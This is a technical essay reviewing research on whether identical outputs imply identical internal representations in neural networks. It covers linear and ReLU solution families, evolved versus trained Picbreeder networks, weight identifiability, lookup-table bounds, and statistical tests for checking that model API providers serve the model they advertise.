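For the addition task, we can find the smallest weights by hand. The squared weights add up to 4 in both network A and network B. In a third network, one hidden unit computes c(x1 + x2), its output weight is 1/c, and the other unit is unused. The squared weights then add up to 2c² + 1/c², which has a minimum of about 2.83 at c ≈ 0.84. The only other arrangements that reach this minimum rotate the activity across both units. In this third network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical hidden patterns because the hidden layer keeps only the sum, which is all the task requires. The cosine between the two patterns is therefore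 1, compared with 0 in A and 0.71 in B.

To show how much freedom the general and least-squares families have, Braun and colleagues trained networks to link items to their places in a hierarchy, such as a classification of animals and plants. The inputs were random vectors, and the outputs stated which branches each item belonged to. They then picked a solution in which the items' hidden patterns, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. This solution's similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, the hidden patterns of two items are more alike the closer the items are in the hierarchy. In the minimum-weight-norm solution, the matrix reflects both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs.

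Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix also depends on the choice of weights.

This matters when comparing networks with each other or with brains. The researchers simulated random walks through the solutions of a task, changing the hidden layer while keeping the function the same. A decoder fitted to the hidden activity at the start of a walk soon stopped working. When a walk passed through task-agnostic solutions, the correlation between two networks' similarity matrices varied unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function, while between task-specific networks it was steady. But a minimum-weight-norm network and a minimum-representation-norm network didn't match perfectly even when they computed the same function.

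Another common method uses linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. Here too, the family mattered more than the function. Predictions between networks with different functions worked best when the source was a least-squares solution, because its hidden layer also carries information that its own task doesn't use. A good prediction can therefore come from information unrelated to what either network computes.

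### What selects among the solutions

Networks and brains often have representations that reflect the task. If computing the function doesn't require such representations, there must be another reason for them. Braun and colleagues examined whether some ways of computing the function have practical advantages over others.

In these networks, error on new data depends only on the map W₂W₁. A network with an elephant in its hidden layer can have the same map as one with a hierarchy, so better performance on new data can't be the explanation.

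Robustness to noisy inputs fails to determine the similarity matrix for the same reason. Random noise of variance σ² in each input adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss, where ‖ ‖² is the size defined above. This added term favours least-squares solutions, which still allow almost any similarity matrix.

Noise in the weights is different. An error in an output weight does more damage when the hidden activity that it multiplies is large, and an error in an incoming weight does more damage when the output weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the part of the expected loss that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to

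‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X holds the training inputs. Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, and they are task-specific. For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sum is 6 for network A and 9 for network B, and the lowest possible value is about 4.9. All of these networks give the same answers, but they cope differently with small errors in their own weights.

Braun and colleagues suggest that shared representations in brains and artificial networks may come from pressure for this kind of robustness, for example through training methods that penalise large weights. That is plausible, but their analysis doesn't cover how a network reaches its solution. So anyone inferring a function from a similarity matrix needs separate evidence about which family the network is in.

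### Networks with nonlinear units

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks in general. To test whether these networks have similar freedom, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Starting from small weights, the network learned a task-specific representation. They then adjusted it until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the label it gave each training image stayed the same. The adjusted network matches the original less closely than in the linear case, because its output values could change as long as the labels did not.

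A further test changed networks in three ways that preserved their function exactly: rescaling units, duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding "nuisance" units with outgoing weights of zero. The second unit of network B is a nuisance unit. None of these changes affected the error on new images, either without noise or with noise in the inputs. With noise in the weights, the altered networks got worse faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Nuisance units do harm because noise makes their outgoing weights nonzero, so their activity affects the output.

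*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) turns these observations into theorems for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It considers only changes that preserve the function on every possible input, and proves that every symmetry in its catalogue affects the hidden activity by adding, duplicating or scaling features. A feature here is one unit's activity across all the inputs. The similarity matrix then splits into an essential part, from features that the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from features whose effects on the output cancel or are zero.

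The auxiliary part can outweigh the essential one. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU units on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It found six solutions in two groups, and the similarity matrices of solutions from different groups were almost uncorrelated. These solutions agree on the four cases of the task but compute different functions on inputs between them, so they don't show that one function can have different geometries.

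To show that, the researchers took a unit from a solution in one group and added it, with an outgoing weight of zero, to a solution in the other. They duplicated the unit and scaled up its activity. The output never changed, but the solution's similarity matrix moved towards those of the group the unit came from.

A network with more units can compute the same function in more ways. Suppose an evaluator compares a ReLU network's similarity matrix with a fixed reference, such as one from brain recordings. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of correlations available to networks with the same function grows with the width of the hidden layer until it reaches a limit, and that this limit doesn't depend on the function. If the P test inputs are affinely independent, which is typical when P is no larger than the input dimension, the range extends from almost −1 to almost 1. Reaching that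 range takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum needed to compute the function, or 4,949 extra units for 100 images. These networks provably exist, but ordinary training may never produce such extreme cases.

As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights can remove the freedom. The auxiliary features disappear, and each remaining feature counts in the similarity matrix in proportion to its contribution to the function. The theorem has two conditions. First, the network must be able to compute the function using only ReLU units whose kinks, the points where a unit's total passes zero, show up in the output. Second, the function must determine how the computation is divided between units with opposite incoming weights, since their kinks are in the same place. Theiss and colleagues guarantee this second condition by requiring certain matrices built from the weights to be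 linearly independent.

All six XOR solutions meet the theorem's conditions, so for each of their functions, the networks with the smallest weights have the same similarity matrix at every width. The theorem doesn't apply to a ReLU network that adds two numbers, because the sum s = x1 + x2 has no kinks and the network has to compute something like ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), in which the kinks cancel.

Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their catalogue contains every way for two networks to compute the same function, and they leave out deeper networks. They use their results to argue against the idea that harder tasks, which have fewer solutions, must make networks more alike. Developers usually make networks larger as tasks get harder, and the added width may make up for the solutions that the harder task rules out.

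### Two networks that draw the same skull

We need pairs of networks that do the same thing but came about in different ways to find out which solutions a real search produces. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found such pairs using Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced the next generation by randomly changing the networks that generated them. People had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

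Each picture came from its own small network, which took a pixel's position and returned its colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input. One can also draw a picture for any hidden unit by colouring each pixel according to how active the unit is there.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, and the two skulls look the same.

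The hidden units of the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units in all 12 hidden layers show an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight smeared or broke up the image. They chose the paper's examples to show each network at its best while staying representative, and they published the complete set so readers can check the selection.

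They call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. Fractured means that separate parts of the network handle what should be one regularity, such as the symmetry between the two halves of a face. Entangled means that features that should vary independently change together. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

One objection is that the trained network might look disorderly only because the researchers examined it unit by unit. In a linear network, rotating the hidden layer and adjusting the next layer's weights to match can scramble every unit without changing the similarity matrix. Kumar and colleagues tested this objection by plotting the main directions of variation in the hidden activity instead of single units, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked fractured, and the evolved one still produced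 meaningful variations, so the choice of viewpoint is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify. The evolved network grew from a simple one, guided by people who tend to like symmetry, while the trained network started at full size with a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier work that used the same evolutionary algorithm to match a fixed picture without human guidance. The resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals, which suggests that open-ended search matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

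Critics have since shown that wiring matters too. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for unified representations limited, because humans curated the process that produced Picbreeder's pictures. They kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, gave its weights new random values, and trained it by gradient descent. Some of its hidden units became symmetrical. They then developed a method that removes units whose activity closely resembles that of another unit in the same layer. The method cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical features. For each picture, the results were best with a particular number of layers.

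To measure this, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and used an AI model that interprets images to check whether the result still showed, for example, a skull. Three standard methods for removing weights scored 0 on every picture. Do and colleagues' own method started at 5 to 7% of weights and did better with stronger training algorithms. These numbers should be interpreted with some care, because a weight that hardly affects the picture passes the test as well as one that neatly opens the mouth.

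Two of the original researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also helped to show that gradient descent can produce less fractured networks, in *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the hidden activity of the first, and the first has to fit its task while keeping its activity easy to compress. The hidden units of a network trained this way to draw a butterfly look much more regular than those of an ordinary one, though the pictures are nearly identical. The solution gradient descent reaches therefore depends on what the network is trained to do besides fit its task.

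### Does it matter how the network draws the skull?

The internal difference between two networks that give the same answers could matter in practice if it affects what happens when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026) looked for such an effect in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their simplest case is the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. In a ReLU network they built by hand, a single weight controls the slope of both arms. Networks trained from random weights generally have no such weight.

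They repeatedly fine-tuned both kinds of network on the right arm only, first towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original. The hand-built networks preserved the left arm, which the fine-tuning never covered, much better than the other kind did. Evolved picture networks showed the same advantage over trained ones. An evaluator who could continue the training could therefore distinguish networks that give identical answers.

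But the hand-built network also lost its shared structure if the new slope was too far from the old one. There also isn't always one best structure. Between −1 and 1, the V is also a piece of a repeating zigzag, and a network organised around the zigzag might have a weight that changes its frequency instead of its slope. Both networks would be unified, but they would produce different outputs outside that range. The experiments are also small, and the researchers chose fine-tuning targets to suit the unified networks.

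Kumar and colleagues' claims about large language models go much further than this evidence. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations in large models too, and that this may harm generalisation, creativity and learning. Their first example is GPT-3, an early large language model, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but was wrong in all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They call this clear evidence that the model used different procedures for different objects.

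The kind of object evidently affected the answer, but that doesn't show that the model had separate procedures for different objects. A model with a single procedure for adding would make the same mistake if the word "geese" distorted one of the numbers as the model read it. GPT-4's correct answers about animals don't settle the matter either. Kumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have unified its way of counting, but grant that it might only cover more cases, as the trained skull network covers every pixel.

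Their better evidence comes from researchers who looked inside models. One analysis they cite found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello used many narrow rules for particular squares where a person would use a few general ones. Studies of arithmetic in language models found similar collections of shortcuts. These findings fit the hypothesis, but unlike the skull network, these models can't be compared with a unified network that gives the same answers.

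Kumar and colleagues call their paper a position paper and say they don't want to imply that all systems trained by gradient descent must be fractured. They also consider it possible that enough data would fix the problem. A network that had to draw trillions of different skulls might eventually learn that skulls are symmetrical, or it might just get better at drawing them in pieces. They left that experiment for future work, even a version with only two skulls.

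## When outputs do constrain what is inside

The tanh network with four hidden units belonged to a family of 384 networks that compute the same function. Unless one of the units is superfluous, no other weights in the same layout compute that function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues trace results of this kind to Héctor Sussmann's 1992 work on the uniqueness of the weights. An evaluator who knew the layout of such a network and its output for every possible input could in principle work out the weights, except for the order and signs of the units.

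Networks A and B escape this because they are linear. Nonlinear units leave traces in the output.

### Kinks that reveal the weights

In a ReLU network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit's output has a kink along the straight line in the input plane where the unit's total passes zero. The line's position fixes the unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the total) up to a common factor. The change of slope across the line shows how strongly the unit affects the network's output. For almost all weight settings, the function therefore determines the weights up to reordering the units and rescaling their weights, except in coincidences such as two units having the same line.

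A second hidden layer can cover up the kinks of the first. Compare these two functions:

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 2) and ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − 1)

Both functions are 0 up to x = 2 and equal x − 2 after that. The inner unit switches on at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, but the outer unit is still off at both points, so neither kink appears in the output.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues work out exactly when this kind of thing happens in networks with two hidden layers, provided the first has at least two units and is no wider than the input. Apart from coincidences, the function fails to fix the weights in three cases:

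- some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on
- some second-layer unit has only positive ones, so it never switches off and behaves like a unit in network A
- every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, negative weights from all the others and a negative bias, which hides a kink as in the example above

If each weight and bias were independently as likely to be positive as negative, a network's function would determine its weights in about 53% of networks with two units in each hidden layer, and in about 99% of those with ten in each. With ten units in the first layer and 10,000 in the second, the function would almost never determine the weights, because roughly one second-layer unit in a thousand has weights and a bias that all share the same sign. Some of these failures are harmless because the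 undetermined weights belong to a unit that never switches on.

The assumptions are a bigger limitation. The evaluator has to know the layout, since a wider network can always hold duplicates and nuisance units, and has to know the function everywhere, not just on a test set. An evaluator also cannot extend the result to deep networks by checking two layers at a time. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which the weights are identifiable for the first two layers together and for the last two, but not for all three.

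### Two language models with the same probabilities

Large language models are far from meeting the conditions of these theorems. A weaker result does apply to them, even when the two models have different architectures.

The last hidden layer of a language model is a vector h of d numbers. A readout matrix W, with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, turns h into scores Wh, called logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models have the same logits for every input, an invertible linear map takes one model's last hidden layer to the other's. They assume that both layers have d units, that the values of h span all d dimensions, and that both readout matrices have rank d, so every direction in the hidden layer affects the logits.

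The argument is short. Write h′ and W′ for the second model, so that Wh = W′h′ for every input. Because W has rank d, some matrix V undoes it, and VW is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by V gives

h = VW′h′.

So one fixed matrix, VW′, maps every h′ to the matching h. This matrix must be invertible, because the patterns h span all d dimensions and the outputs of a non-invertible matrix would span fewer.

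Equal probabilities are slightly weaker evidence than equal logits, since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Subtracting one token's logit from all the others removes the constant, and the same argument works for the differences as long as changing the layer's output in any direction changes at least one of them. If the readout also adds a bias, the map between the two layers may include a shift, which makes it affine instead of linear.

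Networks A and B don't meet the conditions. They have two hidden units but only one output, so their readouts have rank 1. A language model usually has far more tokens in its vocabulary than units in its last hidden layer, so its readout can easily have full rank.

If an invertible affine map relates two models' last layers, any quantity that a linear formula can compute from one layer can also be computed from the other with a different linear formula. But the map can change angles, distances, the similarity matrix and the activity of single units. For example, a single hidden unit encodes x1 in network A, but in network B x1 is the first unit minus the second.

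Lee and Kondor apply this to probes, which are small programs that researchers train to read a property from hidden activity. If a type of probe works only in one coordinate system, its success or failure may depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The families of probes that stay the same under every affine change of coordinates, and have only finitely many adjustable coefficients, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the simplest useful case. On a test of agreement across tokens, a restricted type of quadratic probe scored 16.8 to 20 percentage points higher than linear probes on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones. So if a linear probe doesn't detect a property, the property may still be there in a form that a slightly more complex probe can read.

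### Finding a layer's width from the logits

The logits also give evidence about the width of the model's last hidden layer. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 768 units in that layer. If an evaluator collects its logits for many prompts as the columns of a matrix, that matrix equals W times the matrix of hidden patterns. A product of matrices can't have a higher rank than either factor, so the logit matrix has rank at most 768, however many prompts the evaluator tries.

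Suppose, for example, that a model has two hidden units and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the rows of its readout are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit is then always the sum of the first two. An evaluator who noticed this in enough outputs could conclude that the three logits depend on only two independent numbers.

With the larger model, the evaluator can add prompts one at a time and compute the rank after each. If the rank rises to 768 and stays there, the last hidden layer must have at least 768 units. It could be wider, because a layer of 1,000 units might have 232 that don't affect the outputs. By the constancy rule, the outputs identify the smallest width that could have produced them but not the actual width.

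In practice, a readout bias can add one dimension to the measured rank, and so can using the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits. Rounding errors also raise the measured rank, so the evaluator has to look for a sharp drop in how much each further dimension contributes. The bound fails if the model applies another nonlinear step after the readout, unless the evaluator knows the step and can undo it. A service that reports only the few most likely tokens doesn't provide the full vectors that the method needs.

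### Earlier layers

The affine result applies only to the last hidden layer because only the readout after it is linear. Activations from earlier layers pass through nonlinear steps before they reach the output, and two models could compute in different orders and still end up with the same last hidden layer.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to earlier layers and distinguishes two claims that researchers often conflate. A representation is statistically identifiable if training the same model again gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors behind the data, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture. Two training runs could produce the same representation without separating position from colour,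 so structural identifiability needs a further assumption about how the data arose.

Their main theorem is about the first kind. Let g be the part of the network that maps the chosen layer to the output, and suppose that ideal training always leads to the same outputs. If g locally stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then the layer's activity in two training runs differs by no more than

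ε = cΔ√(2L + L²)

once we have rotated, reflected and shifted one of them to fit the other. The numbers c and Δ don't depend on the model. When L is 0, the rest of the network preserves distances, and the two layers match exactly after this adjustment. For L = 0.1 the square root is 0.46, and for L = 0.01 it is still 0.14. To make the bound ten times smaller, one has to make the distortion about a hundred times smaller.

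The condition on g is strict. In network B, g ignores the second hidden unit, so it shrinks some distances to zero and no value of L works. The condition also fails at any layer that carries information later layers discard, and I expect many layers of a language model carry such information. Nelson and colleagues call the condition difficult to test, but note that several popular training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

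The paper also reports that near-identifiability holds in ready-made pretrained models. Independent component analysis, a standard method that looks for directions along which the activity varies independently, largely removed the remaining freedom to rotate the layer. In a model trained on microscope images of cells, the same method separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches, which helped the model on new data. That is some evidence that the directions correspond to real factors, at least in this case.

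### Nearly the same probabilities

An evaluator will never encounter two separately trained models whose probabilities agree exactly. Whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent representations depends on how "nearly" is defined.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much two models' output distributions differ. For a given input, it averages log p(y) − log p′(y) over the answers y that the first model would give, where p(y) and p′(y) are the first and second models' probabilities for y. Answers that the first model almost never gives therefore have little effect on it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map comes close to matching their representations.

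Their construction works with as few as two hidden units and four labels. Suppose two models classify pictures as cat, dog, ship or truck. Each model assigns every label an arrow of length ρ, and gives each picture a hidden pattern of length 1 that points the same way as the arrow for its label. The arrows point in these directions:

| | East | North | West | South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
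| First model | cat | dog | ship | truck |
| Second model | cat | ship | dog | truck |

The logit for a label is the inner product of its arrow with the picture's pattern. It equals ρ for the correct label, 0 for the two labels at right angles to it, and −ρ for the opposite one. For a picture of a cat, both models strongly favour "cat", but the first considers "ship" the least likely label and the second "dog". Longer arrows make this disagreement matter less and less to the KL divergence:

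| ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 |

The hidden patterns do not change, and no affine map can turn the first model's set into the second's, because affine maps preserve midpoints. The midpoint between cat and ship is the same as the midpoint between dog and truck in the first model, but not in the second.

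This is consistent with the theorem about equal probabilities, because the probabilities here are never exactly equal. At ρ = 10, the models' logits for "dog" on a picture of a cat differ by 10, so an evaluator who saw all the logits could tell the models apart from one picture. An evaluator who saw only labels drawn at random from the probabilities would find it much harder, because the first model labels a cat "dog" only about once in 22,000 draws, and the second does so far less often.

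Nielsen and colleagues show that something similar can happen to models that fit their training data almost perfectly, if each input has only one correct label. They then trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some pairs of models performed about equally well but had substantially different representations, apparently for much the same reason as in the construction. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such pairs, but not that most pairs are like this.

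To get a guarantee, they replace the KL divergence with a distance that gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. For each label y, it compares the models' log-probabilities across inputs x:

√Var_x[ log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y) ]

Here ψ(y) measures how much the first model's log-probability for y varies relative to that of a fixed reference label, and ψ′(y) does the same for the second model. The full distance is the largest of several such numbers. Some are computed with inputs and labels swapped, and others by comparing the scaling factors. In the example with four labels, longer arrows raise the log-probability differences and the scaling factors in the same proportion, so this distance does not shrink as ρ grows.

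If the distance between two models is at most ε, their representations differ by at most 2Mε on a matching measure of dissimilarity, where M is the number of hidden dimensions. For M = 768, the bound is 1,536ε, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is very small. The evaluator also needs accurate log-probabilities for labels that the model would almost never choose, and sampling the model's answers won't provide them. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other under this distance and had more similar representations, which fits the claim that large models converge.

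### A table with every answer in it

All these theorems assume something about the system's form, such as ReLU units or a linear readout. Without such an assumption, we can't rule out that the system only looks up its answers.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine of this kind that could hold a conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every exchange that somebody could type in that time and keep those in which one party's replies make sense. Whenever the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

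One objection to Block's machine is the size of its list. With 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answered that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. That is a fair reply when the question is what "intelligent" means, but an evaluator is testing an actual machine and can rule out any internal structure that wouldn't fit inside it.

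*There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a memorizing machine could sustain a conversation. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, each second of conversation multiplies the number of entries the machine needs by about 100,000. A machine the size of the universe, storing one bit in every Planck volume (an extremely small unit from physics), would run out of storage after 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals need to cross the machine reduces this to 27 seconds. A spherical machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

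The same arithmetic applies to simpler tasks. Two 10-bit numbers make a 20-bit input, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A table of all their sums takes up about 1.4 megabytes, so a 2-megabyte program that always adds correctly might just look up each answer in such a table. Two 100-bit numbers make a 200-bit input, so the table would need 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is more than ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. A program that computes the sums would hardly need to be longer for 100-bit numbers than for 10-bit ones.

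Nobody can test 2²⁰⁰ inputs, however, and a system might have stored just the ones that the evaluator tries. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates how many correct answers it takes to exclude this when we know the length of the program. Suppose the evaluator tests N inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different from each other. The table then has 2N distinct entries, and even with the best possible code it takes up at least

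2N log₂(2N) bits.

If a table of the questions and answers would be longer than the program, the program can't be such a table. For a program of one megabyte, about 214,000 correct answers are enough to rule this out. By the same calculation, a language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has room for about 1.8 billion question-and-answer pairs, so a benchmark with a few thousand questions can't rule out that the model has memorised all the answers.

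The formula assumes that the table stores both inputs and outputs. A commenter pointed out that a program could shorten its input with a simple rule and use the result as a position in the table. Counting only the distinct outputs gives a safer limit in that case, and Harwood agreed.

Excluding a complete table still leaves many possibilities. The program might compute a different function that agrees on the tested inputs, or combine a small table with some calculation. For example, it could add two 100-bit numbers by looking up the sum of two bits and a carry in an eight-row table, 100 times. People add by hand in the same way, and this would not usually be called memorisation even though it uses a table. A size limit also can't separate networks A and B, which have the same number of weights.

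The evaluator also has to know what the system consists of. Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. He looks brilliant, but his method can be written in one sentence. In a comment on *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?*, a post on detecting structure in unknown programs, a reader gives the similar example of a box with a button that switches on a current. The button may close a circuit, or it may send a radio signal to a computer elsewhere, which sends a signal back. An evaluator who measures the box learns nothing about the size of that computer.

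The reply to that comment suggests timing the response, since a detour through another computer takes longer. Timing can also distinguish algorithms. To sort a million items, bubblesort may need about 500 billion comparisons, while quicksort typically needs some tens of millions. If a program finishes in less time than the hardware needs for 500 billion comparisons, it didn't use bubblesort. A slow answer is much weaker evidence, because a program using quicksort can wait before it replies.

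## Testing whether two systems' outputs differ

Size and timing can rule out some internal structures, but many evaluators have only the answers. They have to establish that two systems' outputs differ before asking what could explain the difference. This requires a statistical test because language models usually sample their answers.

### Comparing two batches of answers

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both batches of outputs come from the same distribution. The evaluator measures how far apart the batches are and works out which values chance alone would produce. If the measured value is higher than 95% of those, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis. When there is no difference, this gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference, depends on the size of the difference and the amount of data.

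Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used such a test to check on companies that sell access to language models. These companies can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, and customers who see only text may not notice. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the company and to a trusted copy of the model. A function k, called a kernel, scores how alike any two answers to a prompt are, and the distance between the batches is the maximum mean discrepancy:

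MMD = (average k within batch 1) + (average k within batch 2) − 2 × (average k between the batches)

If both batches come from the same distribution, answers from different batches are on average as similar as answers from the same batch, so the distance is close to zero. To estimate how large the distance could be by chance, the evaluator can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new batches, recompute the distance, and repeat this many times.

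The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden statistical watermark. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them failed. Some were as far from Meta's published weights as an entirely different model would be.

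The kernel acts as a further projection. If k records only whether answers are correct, the test can find only differences in accuracy. A kernel that counts matching positions can also miss differences. Suppose one model answers "aa" or "bb" with equal probability, and another answers "ab" or "ba" with equal probability. Two answers from the same model match in both positions half the time and in neither the other half, so the average number of matches is 1. Two answers from different models always match in exactly one position. The distance is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, although the two models never give the same answer.

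### Honest copies of one model also differ

A failed test shows that a provider's outputs differ from those of one reference copy, but the provider may still be serving the advertised model. Providers choose their own temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, and may also penalise repetition or add hidden instructions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider. In its own experiments, the same test's power to detect quantization of a smaller model was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

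*API-TAIL* (2026), in which the company TokenRhythm Technologies tests its own method, therefore uses a composite null hypothesis that the answers come from the advertised model under some legitimate configuration. The evaluator raises an alarm only if the result would be unusual under all 16 to 19 such configurations, which makes detection much harder. Suppose a provider secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, and the evaluator can make 200 requests. In this setting, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power, and neither did a test that ranks each of the provider's answers against 100 answers from a local copy. Those ranks should be evenly spread if both sets of answers come from the same model, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

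The company's own method measures how surprising each answer is under the advertised model. It adjusts the temperature to fit the batch as a whole, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. In 13 of 16 settings, its power against 10% substitution was at least 0.69. But it never detected 10% substitution when the substitute was an older release of the advertised model, served by its developer with default settings, and at 25% substitution its power was only 0.07. An evaluator who accepts more configurations as honest has fewer false alarms but must treat more systems as the same.

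### When a test finds nothing

Suppose one system answers 60% of all possible questions correctly and another 62%. To detect this with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, an evaluator who gives each system its own random questions needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.02² ≈ 9,300

questions per system. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 from the power, and the two products are the variances of a single right-or-wrong answer. With 500 questions per system, the power is only about 10%, so nine evaluators out of ten would find no significant difference.

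Giving both systems the same questions helps, because then only those that exactly one system answers correctly affect the comparison. If these make up 10% of the questions, a set of about 2,000 is enough.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that two systems are alike. The evaluator first states a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. One test then has to reject the possibility that the first system is better by 2 points or more, and another that it is worse by 2 points or more. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, this amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. Some made-up intervals show how this differs from looking for a difference:

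| 90% interval, in percentage points | Excludes zero? | Within ±2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 to 0.9 | No | Yes |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| −1.8 to 3.0 | No | No |
| 2.5 to 4.5 | Yes | No |

Too little data tends to produce the third interval, which supports neither conclusion. The second shows a real but small difference. *NOLLI* (2026) reports such cases for models that solved puzzles in English and Korean. Four of the 12 models did detectably better in one language, but by at most 4.8 points, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

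Equivalence claims are common for compressed models, but evaluators rarely test them. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims and found none that stated a numerical margin in advance. In one of Singh's experiments, two ways of compressing the same model differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 mathematics questions. The gap was small because differences in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, with 9.1% of the answers right only with the first method and 8.5% right only with the second.

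By Singh's formula, an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points would need 2,730 questions here for 80% power. I think this is too few, because either of the two one-sided tests can fail by chance even if the true difference is zero, and the formula allows for only one of them failing. With 2,730 questions the power is about 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 3,800 questions.

Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

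The choice of margin can decide whether two systems count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that use different designs for routing each token through a few of many subnetworks. With a margin of 0.02 in average prediction error, 5 of 10 pairs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all 10 were. For scale, two training runs of the same design differed by 0.013. Passing such a test shows that the designs perform about equally well, even though they route tokens differently.

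### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

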